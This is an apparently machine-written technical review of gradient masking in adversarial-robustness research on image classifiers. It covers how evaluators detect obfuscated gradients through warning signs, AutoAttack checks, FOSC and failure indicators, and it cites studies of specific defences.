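The other mechanisms often lead evaluators to this mistake. JPEG, PixelDefend and random resizing all make a direct attack difficult, and their designers tested them partly or wholly with attacks on simpler substitutes. The difficulty of a direct attack and the use of a substitute then both raise the score, and the evaluator can't tell how much each contributed.

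### Detectors that the attack ignores

A defence may reject suspicious images instead of trying to classify them. An attacker then has to find a change to the image that causes a wrong answer and avoids detection. An attack designed only to cause a wrong answer will make the detector look better than it is.

Uesato and colleagues tested PixelCNN as a detector on CIFAR-10. PixelCNN gives less probable images higher scores, and ordinary test images average 3.02. Rejecting images that scored above 4.68 removed 1% of natural images and 99.7% of the adversarial examples that ordinary PGD found with a budget of 8.

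They then changed the attacker's objective from J(x) to

J(x) + λ × (PixelCNN score of x),

where λ sets how much weight avoiding detection receives. Lowering this sum makes the model more likely to be wrong and the image more probable. With the same threshold, the detector caught none of the new adversarial examples. PixelCNN even rated them as more probable than the natural images from which the attack had started.

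Adding a detector to an attack's objective works only if the detector's gradient is useful. Another detector measured local intrinsic dimensionality, which summarises how far an image lies from its nearest neighbours inside the network. Its designers included this measure in their attack's objective, and the attack failed every time. Athalye and colleagues explain that the nearest neighbours change as the image moves, so the gradient for the current neighbours points in a misleading direction. Their own attack ignored the detector and searched for images that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The detector accepted 97% of these images as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

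### Nine defences from one conference

The table lists the nine 2018 conference defences that Athalye and colleagues studied, with each defence's accuracy under their attacks. The attack budgets vary, so the figures can't be used to rank the defences.

| Defence | Obstacle to a standard attack | Images | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Discrete code | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Non-differentiable steps and randomness | ImageNet | 0% |
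| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Changing nearest neighbours | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Randomness | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Long inner computation | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Long inner computation | Handwritten digits | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

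The first seven defenses in the table relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues count six as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. Some designers had combined their method with adversarial training, but the table shows results for the method alone. PixelDefend combined with adversarial training was no more robust than adversarial training alone.

The two remaining defences both train on adversarial examples, and the new attacks could not push their accuracy below what their designers had claimed. Cascade adversarial training, which takes some of its examples from a previously trained model, is the weaker of the two. It kept 15% accuracy at about half the usual perturbation budget, where ordinary adversarial training keeps over 70%. Its designers had reported a similarly low figure because they had tested it with a strong attack.

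Seven out of nine is a high proportion, but the sample was small and unusual. Papers that reported high robustness may have been more likely to be accepted, and obscuring weaknesses is one way to get a high score. The study supports the narrower conclusion that expert reviewers could not reliably tell obscured defences from robust ones using the evidence the designers supplied.

The problem has since reappeared in research on privacy. Model inversion attacks try to reconstruct a model's training data, often by following gradients, and some defences alter those gradients. According to *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), evaluators kept testing such defences with fixed attacks and settings, so some of the reported privacy may have come from failed attacks. Earlier work had identified several defences as exceptions to a pattern in which greater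 privacy goes with lower adversarial robustness. When the attacks were adapted to each defence, these defences fitted the pattern much better.

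## Which warning signs appear in ordinary attack results?

The results of a standard attack can contain evidence that the attack worked badly, so an evaluator may have grounds to suspect gradient masking before designing a new attack. Athalye and colleagues list five signs that often accompany obfuscated gradients:

1. An attack that takes one step succeeds more often than one that takes many.
2. A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
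3. An attack with no limit on the size of the change succeeds on fewer than 100% of images.
4. Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
5. A larger budget brings no more success.

Each sign conflicts with something that should hold for a competent attack. Some of these conflicts are outright contradictions, and others are only suspicious.

### Results that cannot be right

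An attacker with no limit on how much it can change an image can replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog, and the attack succeeds if the model recognises the dog. Only a model that gives the same answer to every image could resist. Any other model's true robust accuracy under such an attack is zero, so a higher figure means that the attack failed to find examples that must exist.

Carlini and colleagues derive a similar ceiling for a smaller budget. If each pixel can move by half the brightness range, the attacker can turn every picture into the same grey image. A deterministic model gives that image a single answer, which is right for only one category. With ten equally common categories, the true robust accuracy is therefore at most 10%.

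True accuracy under attack also cannot rise as the budget grows. Every change allowed at a budget of 4 (on the 0–255 scale) is also allowed at 8, so an attack that succeeds at 4 could return the same image at 8. If measured accuracy is higher at 8, the attack at 8 missed adversarial examples that the attack at 4 found. Accuracy that stays the same is weaker evidence of a failing attack, because the larger budget may not make any more images vulnerable.

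The ballot-paper classifiers of Mahmood and colleagues illustrate all of this. For the network trained on ambiguous marks, accuracy under the cross-entropy attack rose with the budget and was still above 60% at a budget of 255, where the attacker can submit any image. The other network's accuracy was level between budgets of 4 and 8 even under the better attack, so this plateau may well have been real.

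### Results that are only suspicious

The remaining signs compare two attacks. A white-box attacker can ignore the model's internals and run any black-box attack, so the best white-box attack is at least as good as the best black-box one. But an evaluator compares two particular algorithms, such as PGD and Square, and PGD may get stuck on an image where Square's random changes happen to work. Carlini and colleagues expect very few such images on a model with useful gradients. If a gradient-free attack does better overall, they regard that as strong evidence of masking.

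Athalye and colleagues call iterative attacks strictly stronger than single-step ones. This is true in principle, since an iterative attack could begin with the same large step, but PGD usually takes smaller steps and may never reach the point that the single-step attack reaches. Suppose that brightening one pixel lowers the margin until the change reaches 0.01, raises it until 0.03, and then lowers it again, so that it is below zero from 0.05 onwards. With a budget of 0.06, the single-step attack jumps straight to 0.06 and succeeds. PGD with steps of 0.02 moves to 0.02, where the gradient points back, and then alternates between 0 and 0.02.

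If random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses, the gradient attack is working badly, because random sampling is a weak attack that succeeds mainly where adversarial examples are common. If a share p of the allowed images are adversarial, the chance that N random samples miss all of them is (1 − p)^N. With 100,000 samples, this is about 0.005% if one allowed image in 10,000 is adversarial, and about 90% if only one in a million is. Athalye and colleagues suggest at least 100,000 samples. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying a few hundred thousand samples on each of about a hundred images, starting with large random changes and accepting only smaller ones after each success.

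When only the weaker attack succeeds on an image, the stronger one has missed an adversarial example, so the robust accuracy measured with the stronger attack is too high by at least that one image. Masked gradients can cause this, but so can too few steps, a badly chosen step size or a programming error.

### The curve of accuracy against budget

The 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues recommend checking for these signs routinely. They describe a plot of accuracy against perturbation budget as one of the most useful diagnostics because it reveals several faults at once. The curve should start at the model's accuracy on unaltered images, never rise, reach the level of random guessing by a budget of half the brightness range, and end at zero. Designers often report accuracy only at the budget for which they claim robustness, which leaves out the part of the curve where the correct accuracy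 is known in advance.

Some attacks look for the smallest change that causes an error, so one run gives the whole curve of accuracy against budget. Suppose the smallest changes found for five images are 1, 3, 3, 6 and 20. Accuracy is 80% at a budget of 2, 40% at 4, 20% at 8 and zero from 20 onwards. PGD works within a fixed budget, so the evaluator has to run it again for each point, or search for the smallest successful budget for each image.

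The step size has to grow with the budget. If PGD starts at the original image and takes 100 steps of size 1 on the 0–255 scale, it can move a pixel by at most 100. Beyond that budget, its success rate will stay level whatever the model's gradients are like.

Another check is to double the number of attack steps. If the attack then succeeds on more images, it had not finished, and the first measurement of accuracy under attack was too high. Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet usually converge within 1,000 steps at a perturbation budget of 8, but they mention cases that needed a million. Black-box attacks often need more than 100,000 queries. The threat model also gives little reason to stop after 100 steps, since few real attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

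The guidelines also recommend at least one attack that uses only the model's final answer. Such attacks are slow, but a designer has fewer ways to disrupt them by accident. For example, rounding a model's output probabilities can defeat an attack that relies on small changes in them, but an attack can still use the model's final answers. Another check is a transfer attack from a similar model, which should succeed less often than a direct attack.

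### An invented results table

Suppose an evaluator tests a classifier on 1,000 images, 100 from each of ten categories. The classifier labels 92% of them correctly when it isn't attacked. The table shows its percentage accuracy under four attacks, with budgets on the 0–255 scale. PGD's step size grows with the budget.

| Attack | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 81 | 57 | 44 | 35 | 31 |
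| PGD, 100 steps | 78 | 64 | 52 | 41 | 34 |
| Square | 80 | 43 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Random search, 100,000 samples | 92 | 90 | 83 | 60 | 45 |

The results at a budget of 2 look normal, since PGD does the most damage. At 8, a single gradient step leaves 57% of images correct and PGD leaves 64%, so the one-step attack is better than the iterative one. Square leaves only 43%, so a black-box attack is also better than a white-box one. At 255, PGD still leaves 34% correct, although every one of them has an adversarial example. The figure for 128 is also too high to be the true accuracy, which the grey-image argument limits to 10%.

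The other two signs are absent. PGD's success rate grows with the budget, and random search is always the weakest attack. To rule out the random search sign, the evaluator has to compare results image by image, because an attack with a lower average success rate can still break images that PGD missed. Suppose PGD also broke every image that random search broke.

The model's obscurity to PGD at a budget of 8 is at least 64 − 43 = 21 percentage points. The evaluator should next double the number of steps and check the attack code. If accuracy stays near 64%, masked gradients become the most likely explanation. An evaluator who had run only PGD at budgets of 2 and 8 would have seen a plausible drop in accuracy from 78% to 64% and none of the three warning signs.

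### AutoAttack's warnings and the RobustBench flag

AutoAttack, the standard package of four attacks, checks for one of these signs automatically. Croce and colleagues added the check after testing a model by Xiao and colleagues, who had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%. Square, which ran after the three gradient attacks, accounted for more than 10 percentage points of the drop. When Croce and colleagues ran Square from 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%, so the standard package had found most of the weakness but still overstated the model's robustness.

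AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points (20 images in a test set of 10,000) beyond the gradient attacks. The threshold allows for the few images on which Square succeeds by chance. RobustBench, the public leaderboard, flags the corresponding entries as potentially unreliable. When Croce and colleagues described the system, the model by Xiao and colleagues was the only one flagged. AutoAttack also warns about models that break the leaderboard's entry rules, for example by behaving randomly.

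AutoAttack's automatic checks date from September 2021, according to the copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. As of September 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed the latest change to the code as May 2024. In April 2026, RobustBench still had a column for potentially unreliable AutoAttack results, next to one for the lowest accuracy under any known attack.

The second of those columns can change the ranking. On one of the leaderboards, a model called MeanSparse keeps 44.78% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the model ranked first keeps 42.67%. An attack that used BPDA to get around one of MeanSparse's operations lowered its accuracy to 42.25%. The first-ranked model keeps 42.66% under the strongest known attack against it, so it ranks above MeanSparse.

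The Square check works only if Square finds adversarial examples. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes randomly behaving ensembles of models with masked gradients. These ensembles scored close to the best published models under AutoAttack but had almost no accuracy under adaptive attacks. The masking defeated the gradient attacks and the randomness defeated Square, so comparing their results would reveal little. AutoAttack's separate warning about random behaviour is more useful for such a model.

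### Signs in models trained for privacy

The signs can also appear in models that weren't designed to resist attack. Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any single training example. The usual method limits each example's gradient to a maximum length C during training, then adds random noise in proportion to C and a second setting, σ. Earlier researchers found that some values of C and σ also seemed to make models more robust, but they tested only with gradient attacks.

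*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) repeated those tests on handwritten digits and added other attacks. Against one network with strong noise and a high C, PGD's success rate stopped rising after about ten steps and never reached 100%. A second network design showed no plateau with the same settings, so the masking depended on the architecture as well as the privacy method.

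Boenisch and colleagues then chose three combinations of settings that produced clear masking. PGD stopped improving against these models with more steps or a larger budget. The table compares them with a network of the same design trained without privacy, using two attacks that measure a change by its straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes). The Carlini–Wagner attack uses gradients and has no fixed budget, so the table gives the distance it needed to succeed on every image. The Boundary Attack uses only the model's final answers, starting from an image the model already misclassifies and moving it towards the original.

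| Training | Distance needed by Carlini–Wagner | Boundary Attack success within 1 | Within 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 1.20 | 19.1% | 83.2% |
| σ = 2, C = 5 | 1.34 | 95.3% | 99.7% |
| σ = 2, C = 6 | 1.64 | 80.7% | 95.2% |
| σ = 2, C = 7 | 1.82 | 82.7% | 99.8% |

The private models' apparent gain in robustness was false. The gradient attack needed larger changes to fool them, but the Boundary Attack, which can only produce genuine adversarial examples, fooled them much more easily.

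Boenisch and colleagues also count it as a sign of masking that the Boundary Attack did as well as PGD or better. This comparison is less reliable, because PGD had a limit on each pixel instead of on total distance, so each attack could make changes that the other could not. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.3 gives a distance of 8.4. Changing a single pixel from black to white gives a distance of only 1, but PGD's limit forbids it.

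One of the five signs did not appear, because the Carlini–Wagner attack without a limit succeeded on 100% of images for all three models. For the model with C = 7, however, the attack turned several images completely black, which erased the digit. Its success on those images is therefore poor evidence that the gradients were useful.

### A defence that passes all five checks

Many researchers have treated the absence of the five signs as proof that a defence doesn't rely on obfuscated gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that did this and presents a counterexample.

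The counterexample is Parametric Noise Injection, a defence from 2019 that adds random noise inside the network each time it classifies an image. In its usual form, it replaces each weight v with

v + α × η,

where η is random noise scaled to the spread of the weights in that layer, and α is a strength that the network learns during adversarial training. In the layerwise version, all the weights in a layer share one α. Its designers reported that the defence showed none of the five signs.

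Popovic and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on 100 ImageNet categories with and without the noise. They attacked each model with a single gradient step and with ten steps of PGD. They then repeated the attacks on the noisy model with EOT, averaging the gradient over 25 random draws of the noise at each step. The table shows accuracy in per cent with layerwise noise and a budget of 4 on the 0–255 scale.

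| Model | Unaltered images | One step | One step, averaged | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 10 steps, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 78.12 | 61.72 | – | 50.94 | – |
| With noise | 82.02 | 71.24 | 60.64 | 60.60 | 44.50 |

Under ordinary PGD, the noise appears to add almost 10 points of robust accuracy. Under PGD with averaged gradients, the noisy model is more than 6 points less accurate than the model without noise. Popovic and colleagues tested 16 noisy models, including some based on transformers. In every case, the noise raised accuracy under ordinary PGD and lowered it under averaged PGD.

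The one-step sign is absent because the noise weakens both the one-step attack and PGD, and the table shows that PGD remains stronger with or without averaging. The other comparisons probably miss the problem for similar reasons. Black-box attacks have to work with noisy outputs, and Carlini and colleagues say randomised models are the most common reason gradient-free attacks fail. With a large enough budget, even a poorly aimed attack succeeds. Most of the signs depend on one attack failing more than another, so they can miss a defence that weakens all the attacks.

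Popovic and colleagues did not check for the five signs in the networks that failed under averaging. They relied on the clean result in the defence's original paper, which came from models trained differently from theirs. A complete demonstration would run both tests on one model, but the results were consistent across 16 models, so the conclusion is unlikely to depend on this.

Athalye and colleagues warned in 2018 that their signs might not cover every case of masked gradients. Carlini and colleagues expect that some completely ineffective defences would pass every item on their longer checklist, and they note that some of the strongest defences, including the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, don't satisfy all of them. They included each item because they knew of several flawed evaluations that it would have exposed. The checklist is therefore good at catching familiar mistakes,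 but a clean result rules out only those. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an attack with averaged gradients, but accept that this too will miss some cases.

### How recent papers use the signs

Researchers still use the signs both to investigate odd results and to defend them. In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) attacked EMS-YOLO, a spiking neural network that locates and labels objects in pictures. Ten steps of PGD lowered its accuracy score by 92.0%, but a stronger version with 100 steps lowered it by only 89.4%. They acknowledge that this resembles obfuscated gradients but argue that the gradients are informative. One of their reasons is that white-box attacks did great damage while transfer attacks had almost no effect, which is the reverse of the usual warning sign.

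That argument is weak on its own, because Parametric Noise Injection shows that gradients can mislead an attack without producing the usual signs. Kang and Baek also ran no black-box attack that queries the model, and they left the full AutoAttack package for later work. Their other evidence is better. Both attacks aimed to reduce the model's total confidence in its detections, and the stronger one did this better, removing 89.0% of detections compared with 29.0% for the weaker one. The two may have lowered accuracy by similar amounts because reducing total confidence is a different goal from reducing the accuracy score. If so, the fault is in the choice of loss, and better gradients would not fix it.

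Friedewald, Alla and colleagues (2026), in *When Normalization Selects the Sign*, make the checks a condition for any claim. They studied a small simulated quantum classifier that looks for falsified measurements from a power grid, and trained it in five versions with ten random seeds each. For each of the 50 combinations, they took one example and required four results:

- PGD with a budget 20 times the largest in the main test must fool the model.
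- SPSA, the gradient-free attack, must not reach a higher loss than PGD.
- The reported loss must never fall as the budget grows.
- PGD must reach a higher loss than a random allowed change.

Friedewald and colleagues use the rule that "a failure blocks a robustness claim for that row". They report that all 50 combinations passed and state that this is not evidence of worst-case robustness.

Making the rule binding is an improvement on reporting the checks as supporting evidence, but the checks are lenient. One example per combination can easily miss a problem that affects only some inputs, and ten of the 50 combinations reused the attack results of another version. The check that loss never falls as the budget grows was also certain to pass, because they carried forward the strongest example found at any smaller budget. When they looked at the separate PGD runs, the loss fell at some point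 in 5 of the 40 distinct evaluations. Carrying examples forward is the right way to calculate robustness, since an example that fits a small budget also fits a larger one, but an evaluator looking for warning signs needs the separate runs.

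## What do the gradients and the path of the attack reveal?

The warning signs in a results table come from comparing how many images survive different attacks. An evaluator can also examine a single attack's gradients, the images it tried and the loss at each one. A white-box attack already produces most of this data, so the checks usually take little extra work, and they often show what went wrong.

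### The size of the gradient

The crudest check is to count the images whose gradient is exactly zero. Mahmood and colleagues did this for their ballot-paper classifiers. On a small three-layer network trained only on clear bubbles, the gradient at the first step of PGD was zero for all 500 filled bubbles and for none of the 500 blank ones. Their printed-ballot attack alters only blank bubbles, so these zero gradients would not have hindered it, but an average over both kinds of bubble would not have shown this.

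The count of zero gradients can also underestimate how often an attack fails. With a ResNet-20 trained on ambiguous marks as well as clear bubbles, 179 of 1,000 bubbles gave a zero gradient at the first step. At the same budget, 8 on the 0–255 scale, the cross-entropy attack left 30.4% accuracy and the better attack left none. Some of the failures therefore probably had another cause, such as a gradient that vanished at a later step.

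Gradients can also be large but useless to a single-step attack. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) reports the average gradient length for 25 CIFAR-10 classifiers. It was 0.02 for a network trained on PGD examples with a budget of 8, and 0.74 for one trained on single-step examples with a budget of 16. A single-step attack raised the second network's accuracy from 71% to 77%, while PGD reduced it to 0%. Gomes plotted the loss along the gradient direction for networks of this kind and found that it rose sharply close to the image and then fell steeply, so one large step jumps over the peak.

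Räber and colleagues used a control that does not depend on the gradient's size. They attacked Hyperprior, a learned compression network, with its own gradient and then with random noise in place of the gradient. The two attacks did about equally well, so the researchers attributed Hyperprior's apparent robustness to gradient masking. The control is informative only if many images withstand the attacks, because two attacks that succeed on every image would also do equally well.

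### Comparing the gradient with the loss

A gradient predicts how the loss will change, and an evaluator can test the prediction by changing the image and measuring the result. For a direction v and a step size η, the predicted slope is v · ∇L, and the measured slope is

[L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv)] / 2η.

This is a finite-difference check, and its result depends on η. For example, the toy model rounds each pixel to one decimal place, so its computed gradient at the image (0.50, 0.40) is zero. Using the margin in place of the loss, the predicted slope along v = (1, −1), which raises the first pixel and lowers the second, is also zero. With η = 0.01, both trial images round back to (0.5, 0.4), so the measured slope is zero and the gradient passes the check. With η = 0.06, the trial images have margins of 0.60 and −0.20, and the measured slope is 0.80 / 0.12 = 6.67. Agreement at a tiny η shows that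 the software calculated the gradient correctly. The gradient is useful to an attack only if it also predicts how the loss changes over distances similar to the attack's steps.

Some designers use this check to argue that their defence does not mask gradients. In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) place a set of small trained filters in front of an existing classifier and apply them at random. They train the filters so that the gradients through different filters point in different directions, which makes an average over them less useful to an attacker. On one ImageNet classifier, they measured a median gradient length of 1.67. Along random directions of length 1, the predicted and measured slopes typically differed by 0.005 to 0.008. They concluded from these results that the gradients were informative.

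The numbers do not support that conclusion. An image of the usual size for this classifier contains 150,528 numbers, and in that many dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient. The predicted slope is 1.67 along the gradient, but along a random direction it is typically about 1.67 / √150,528, or 0.004. The reported error is at least as large as the slope the check was meant to confirm. A check along the gradient itself would be far more sensitive.

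Guesmi and Shafique also ran the check with BPDA, treating the filters as the identity in the backward pass, although the filters are differentiable. Their results on another classifier suggest that this substitution makes the gradient worse, since PGD with averaging left 53.8% accuracy without it and 60.2% with it.

### Plotting a slice of the loss

A plot of the loss can show problems that can't be seen from a single number. The evaluator chooses two directions, u and v, and calculates the loss around an input x at x + au + bv for a grid of values of a and b. A steady slope suggests that an attack can follow the gradient. Spikes suggest that the gradient changes too quickly for an attack to follow it reliably, and a plateau suggests that there is no gradient to follow. Räber and colleagues used such plots to compare two settings of the compression network CRDR. Both showed some masking,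 but the more realistic setting looked no worse, which supported their view that masking did not explain that setting's higher accuracy under attack.

The appearance of a plotted loss surface depends heavily on the directions and scale chosen. Guesmi and Shafique plotted the loss along two random directions of length 1, moving up to 3/255 each way (a straight-line distance of about 0.012), and found a smooth and nearly flat surface. Their attack budget of 4/255 per pixel allows a distance of about 6, roughly 500 times as far. Along either plotted direction, a typical pixel changes by less than a hundredth of one brightness level. Almost any differentiable model would look smooth at that scale, so the plot provides little evidence about the region that an attack has to search.

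Even a plot at the right scale shows only two of the many thousands of directions in which an image can change, so a smooth surface is weaker evidence against masking than a rugged surface is for it. Using the gradient's signs as one of the directions helps, because the plot then includes the path a single-step attack would take.

### Graded measures of masking

Gomes proposes treating masking as a matter of degree and tests several ways to measure it, including these:

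- *FGSM–PGD cosine similarity* compares the change made by a single gradient step with the change that PGD reaches after ten steps. It is 1 for changes in the same direction, 0 for changes at right angles and −1 for opposite changes.
- *PGD collinearity* calculates the cosine similarity between the changes after successive steps of PGD, and averages the results.
- *Linearisation error* compares a logit after the attack with the value that the gradient at the original image predicts, as a share of the actual value.

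The table shows some of the results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8. The first three numeric columns give accuracy in per cent. Carmon and colleagues' model is a published defence that uses extra unlabelled images in adversarial training. Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter are also published defences, while gradient clipping only limits the size of the weight updates in ordinary training.

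| Classifier | One step | PGD | AutoAttack | Gradient length | Similarity of one step and PGD | Linearisation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 28.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.206 | 0.07 | 4.03 |
| PGD training | 35.0 | 29.5 | 27.5 | 0.020 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 66.5 | 59.0 | 57.0 | 0.010 | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| Single-step training, budget 16 | 77.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.742 | 0.07 | 11.28 |
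| Gradient clipping | 54.0 | 11.5 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.12 | 4.63 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0 | 73.5 | 39.0 | 0.022 | 0.45 | 2.97 |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5 | 67.5 | 39.0 | 0.021 | 0.48 | 2.01 |

PGD left Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter with higher accuracy than Carmon and colleagues' model, but AutoAttack left them with much lower accuracy. Both defences have similarity scores below 0.5, whereas the other nine published defences that Gomes tested all score at least 0.65. An evaluator who had run only PGD could have seen from these scores that something was wrong.

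The undefended classifier also scores 0.07, although PGD finds all of its weaknesses. A low score means an attack has to change direction, and PGD can often do that successfully. The scores are therefore useful only for comparing models that appear to have some robustness. Gomes adds that scores vary with the network's architecture, so an evaluator first needs a score from a robust model of the same design.

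Gomes judged the measures partly by how closely they followed the difference in accuracy between the single-step attack and stronger ones. A measure that compares the single-step change with PGD's is very likely to follow that difference, so a close match is weak evidence that the measure would detect other kinds of masking. If a defence misled both attacks in the same direction, the similarity score would be high.

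### Has the attack finished?

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, measure how much further an attack could still raise the loss. Their first-order stationary condition (FOSC) uses the gradient g at xᵏ, the image that the attack has reached after k steps. It assumes that this gradient holds everywhere within the budget and calculates how much the loss would rise on moving from xᵏ to the best allowed image. For a budget of ε per pixel around the original image x, this is

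FOSC = ε‖g‖₁ − ⟨xᵏ − x, g⟩.

Here ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in g. The angle brackets denote the sum of the products of corresponding entries in xᵏ − x and g.

Suppose ε is 8 and g is (0.5, −0.25), so ε‖g‖₁ is 8 × 0.75 = 6. If the attack has changed the pixels by (8, −8), the product in angle brackets is 4 + 2 = 6, and FOSC is 0 because the attack has moved each pixel as far as the budget allows in the direction that raises the loss. If the change is (8, 8), the product is 4 − 2 = 2 and FOSC is 4. The second pixel is at the wrong end of its range, and moving it by 16 to the other end would raise the loss by 16 × 0.25 = 4.

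Wang and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network with ten steps of PGD and sorted the resulting images into 20 groups by their FOSC. Groups with lower FOSC had higher average loss and lower accuracy. Wang and colleagues also tracked 20 individual images through the attack. FOSC fell towards zero for all of them, while the loss settled at a different level for each. This makes FOSC easier to compare between images than the loss.

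A FOSC value of zero does not prove that the attack worked, because FOSC is also zero when the gradient is zero. PGD therefore gets a perfect score on the rounding model even though it never moves. An evaluator has to read FOSC together with the length of the gradient. Even when the gradient is clearly nonzero, a low value shows only that no small step would raise the loss, and the loss may still be higher elsewhere within the budget.

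The name "FOSC" can also be misleading, because *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) uses it for the average length of the gradient. *Auto-ART* treats a value above 0.1 as a sign of masking, but this rule would flag two of Gomes's three undefended classifiers.

### Identical settings, different results

Masking can depend on chance. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, studied a popular form of adversarial training that Zhang and colleagues had introduced in 2019. TRADES minimises

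cross-entropy at x + β × KL(probabilities at x, probabilities at x′),

where x′ is the altered image and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The cross-entropy term rewards accuracy on unaltered images. The KL term rewards giving similar answers before and after an attack, and β sets its weight. During training, the attack looks for the x′ that changes the model's probabilities most, without using the correct label.

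Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. Two runs differed only in their random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. The table shows their accuracy in per cent.

| Run | Unaltered images | PGD, 10 steps | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6 | 24.4 | 24.3 | 20.3 |
| Masked | 55.9 | 28.7 | 12.2 | 10.4 |

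The masked run scores higher than the regular run on unaltered images and under PGD, but under AutoAttack it has about half the regular run's accuracy. Researchers often use PGD to choose which version of a network to keep, as Li and colleagues did here, and this would favour the masked run.

They then repeated the training ten times at each of several settings. They counted a run as masked if its accuracy under ten-step PGD was at least 8 percentage points higher than under Square, the gradient-free attack in AutoAttack. The table gives the number of masked runs out of ten at a learning rate of 0.1. The learning rate controls the size of each weight update, and the batch size is the number of images used to calculate that update.

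| β | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 with a batch size of 128 and β at 3 reduced the number of masked runs from ten to zero, but with β at 1, all ten runs were still masked. The number of categories may matter too. With a batch size of 256 and β at 3, none of six CIFAR-10 runs showed masking, compared with all three runs on a 200-category image dataset.

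The 8-point rule makes these counts somewhat conservative, because it misses a run with a gap of 7 points and any run in which Square fails along with PGD. This doesn't change the main result, which is that a single training run at β = 3 and a batch size of 256 could have produced either of two very different levels of robustness.

### How the masking develops

Li and colleagues followed a masked run through training using FOSC and a second measure, step-wise gradient cosine similarity. The second measure is the average cosine similarity between the signs of the gradient at every pair of steps in an attack. If the signs at three steps are (1, −1), (1, −1) and (1, 1), the similarities are 1, 0 and 0, and the average is 0.33. A low average means that the gradient kept pointing the attack in different directions.

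Around the 102nd pass through the training images, FOSC rose sharply and gradient similarity also changed sharply, while accuracy under PGD barely moved. The plotted loss was much more rugged for a masked run than for a regular run with the same settings. Masking also showed in the training data, where accuracy under the training attack caught up with accuracy on unaltered images and sometimes exceeded it, so the attack was helping the model classify the images correctly.

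Li and colleagues think the model had overfitted to its training attack, learning to defeat that attack instead of removing adversarial examples. They tested this by replacing the training attack with standard PGD, which tries to make the model's answer wrong. The masking almost disappeared, which is good evidence that the way TRADES chooses its training examples contributes to it. However, average accuracy on unaltered images fell to 50.3%, compared with 53.4% for regular runs.

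Some masked runs recovered without intervention. In one, accuracy on the unaltered training images dipped slightly just as FOSC dropped almost to zero. Li and colleagues suggest that a difficult batch caused a large weight update, which moved the model out of the rugged region.

As a remedy, they try to trigger this recovery deliberately. After each pass through the training images, they measure FOSC on a separate set of images. If it is above a threshold, they add random noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next pass. They also discard any version of the model whose FOSC is above the threshold, however good its PGD accuracy. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

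| Runs | Unaltered images | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.4 | 24.4 | 20.1 |
| Masked | 54.2 | 27.6 | 12.9 |
| Same seeds as the masked runs, with the remedy | 52.9 | 24.5 | 20.0 |

The remedy removed the false gain under PGD and brought accuracy under AutoAttack back to the regular level. It adds little computation, since the evaluation already computes the attack that FOSC needs. An existing method that smooths the loss by perturbing the weights during training did not help, and with β at 3, all ten runs were masked instead of seven.

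The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the noise from the effect of rejecting versions with a high FOSC. The monitor would miss masking caused by gradients that vanish completely, because FOSC is then zero. The monitor suits TRADES because the gradients there remain large enough to follow but keep changing direction.

### Six indicators of a failed attack

In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) combine several checks into a largely automated procedure. They point out that 13 defences published after the 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues still had faulty evaluations. They think researchers mostly neglected the guidelines because these are hard to apply systematically by hand.

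Each indicator detects one kind of failure and has a corresponding fix. The attack here lowers its loss as it gets closer to a wrong answer.

| Indicator | It fires on an image when | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the software cannot compute it | Use BPDA, or avoid the unstable calculation |
| Unstable predictions | The loss at 100 very close images differs from the original loss by at least 10% on average | Average over random changes (EOT) |
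| Silent success | The attack passed through an adversarial example but returned an image that is not one | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last 10 steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The result fools the substitute model but not the real one | Attack every part of the defence |
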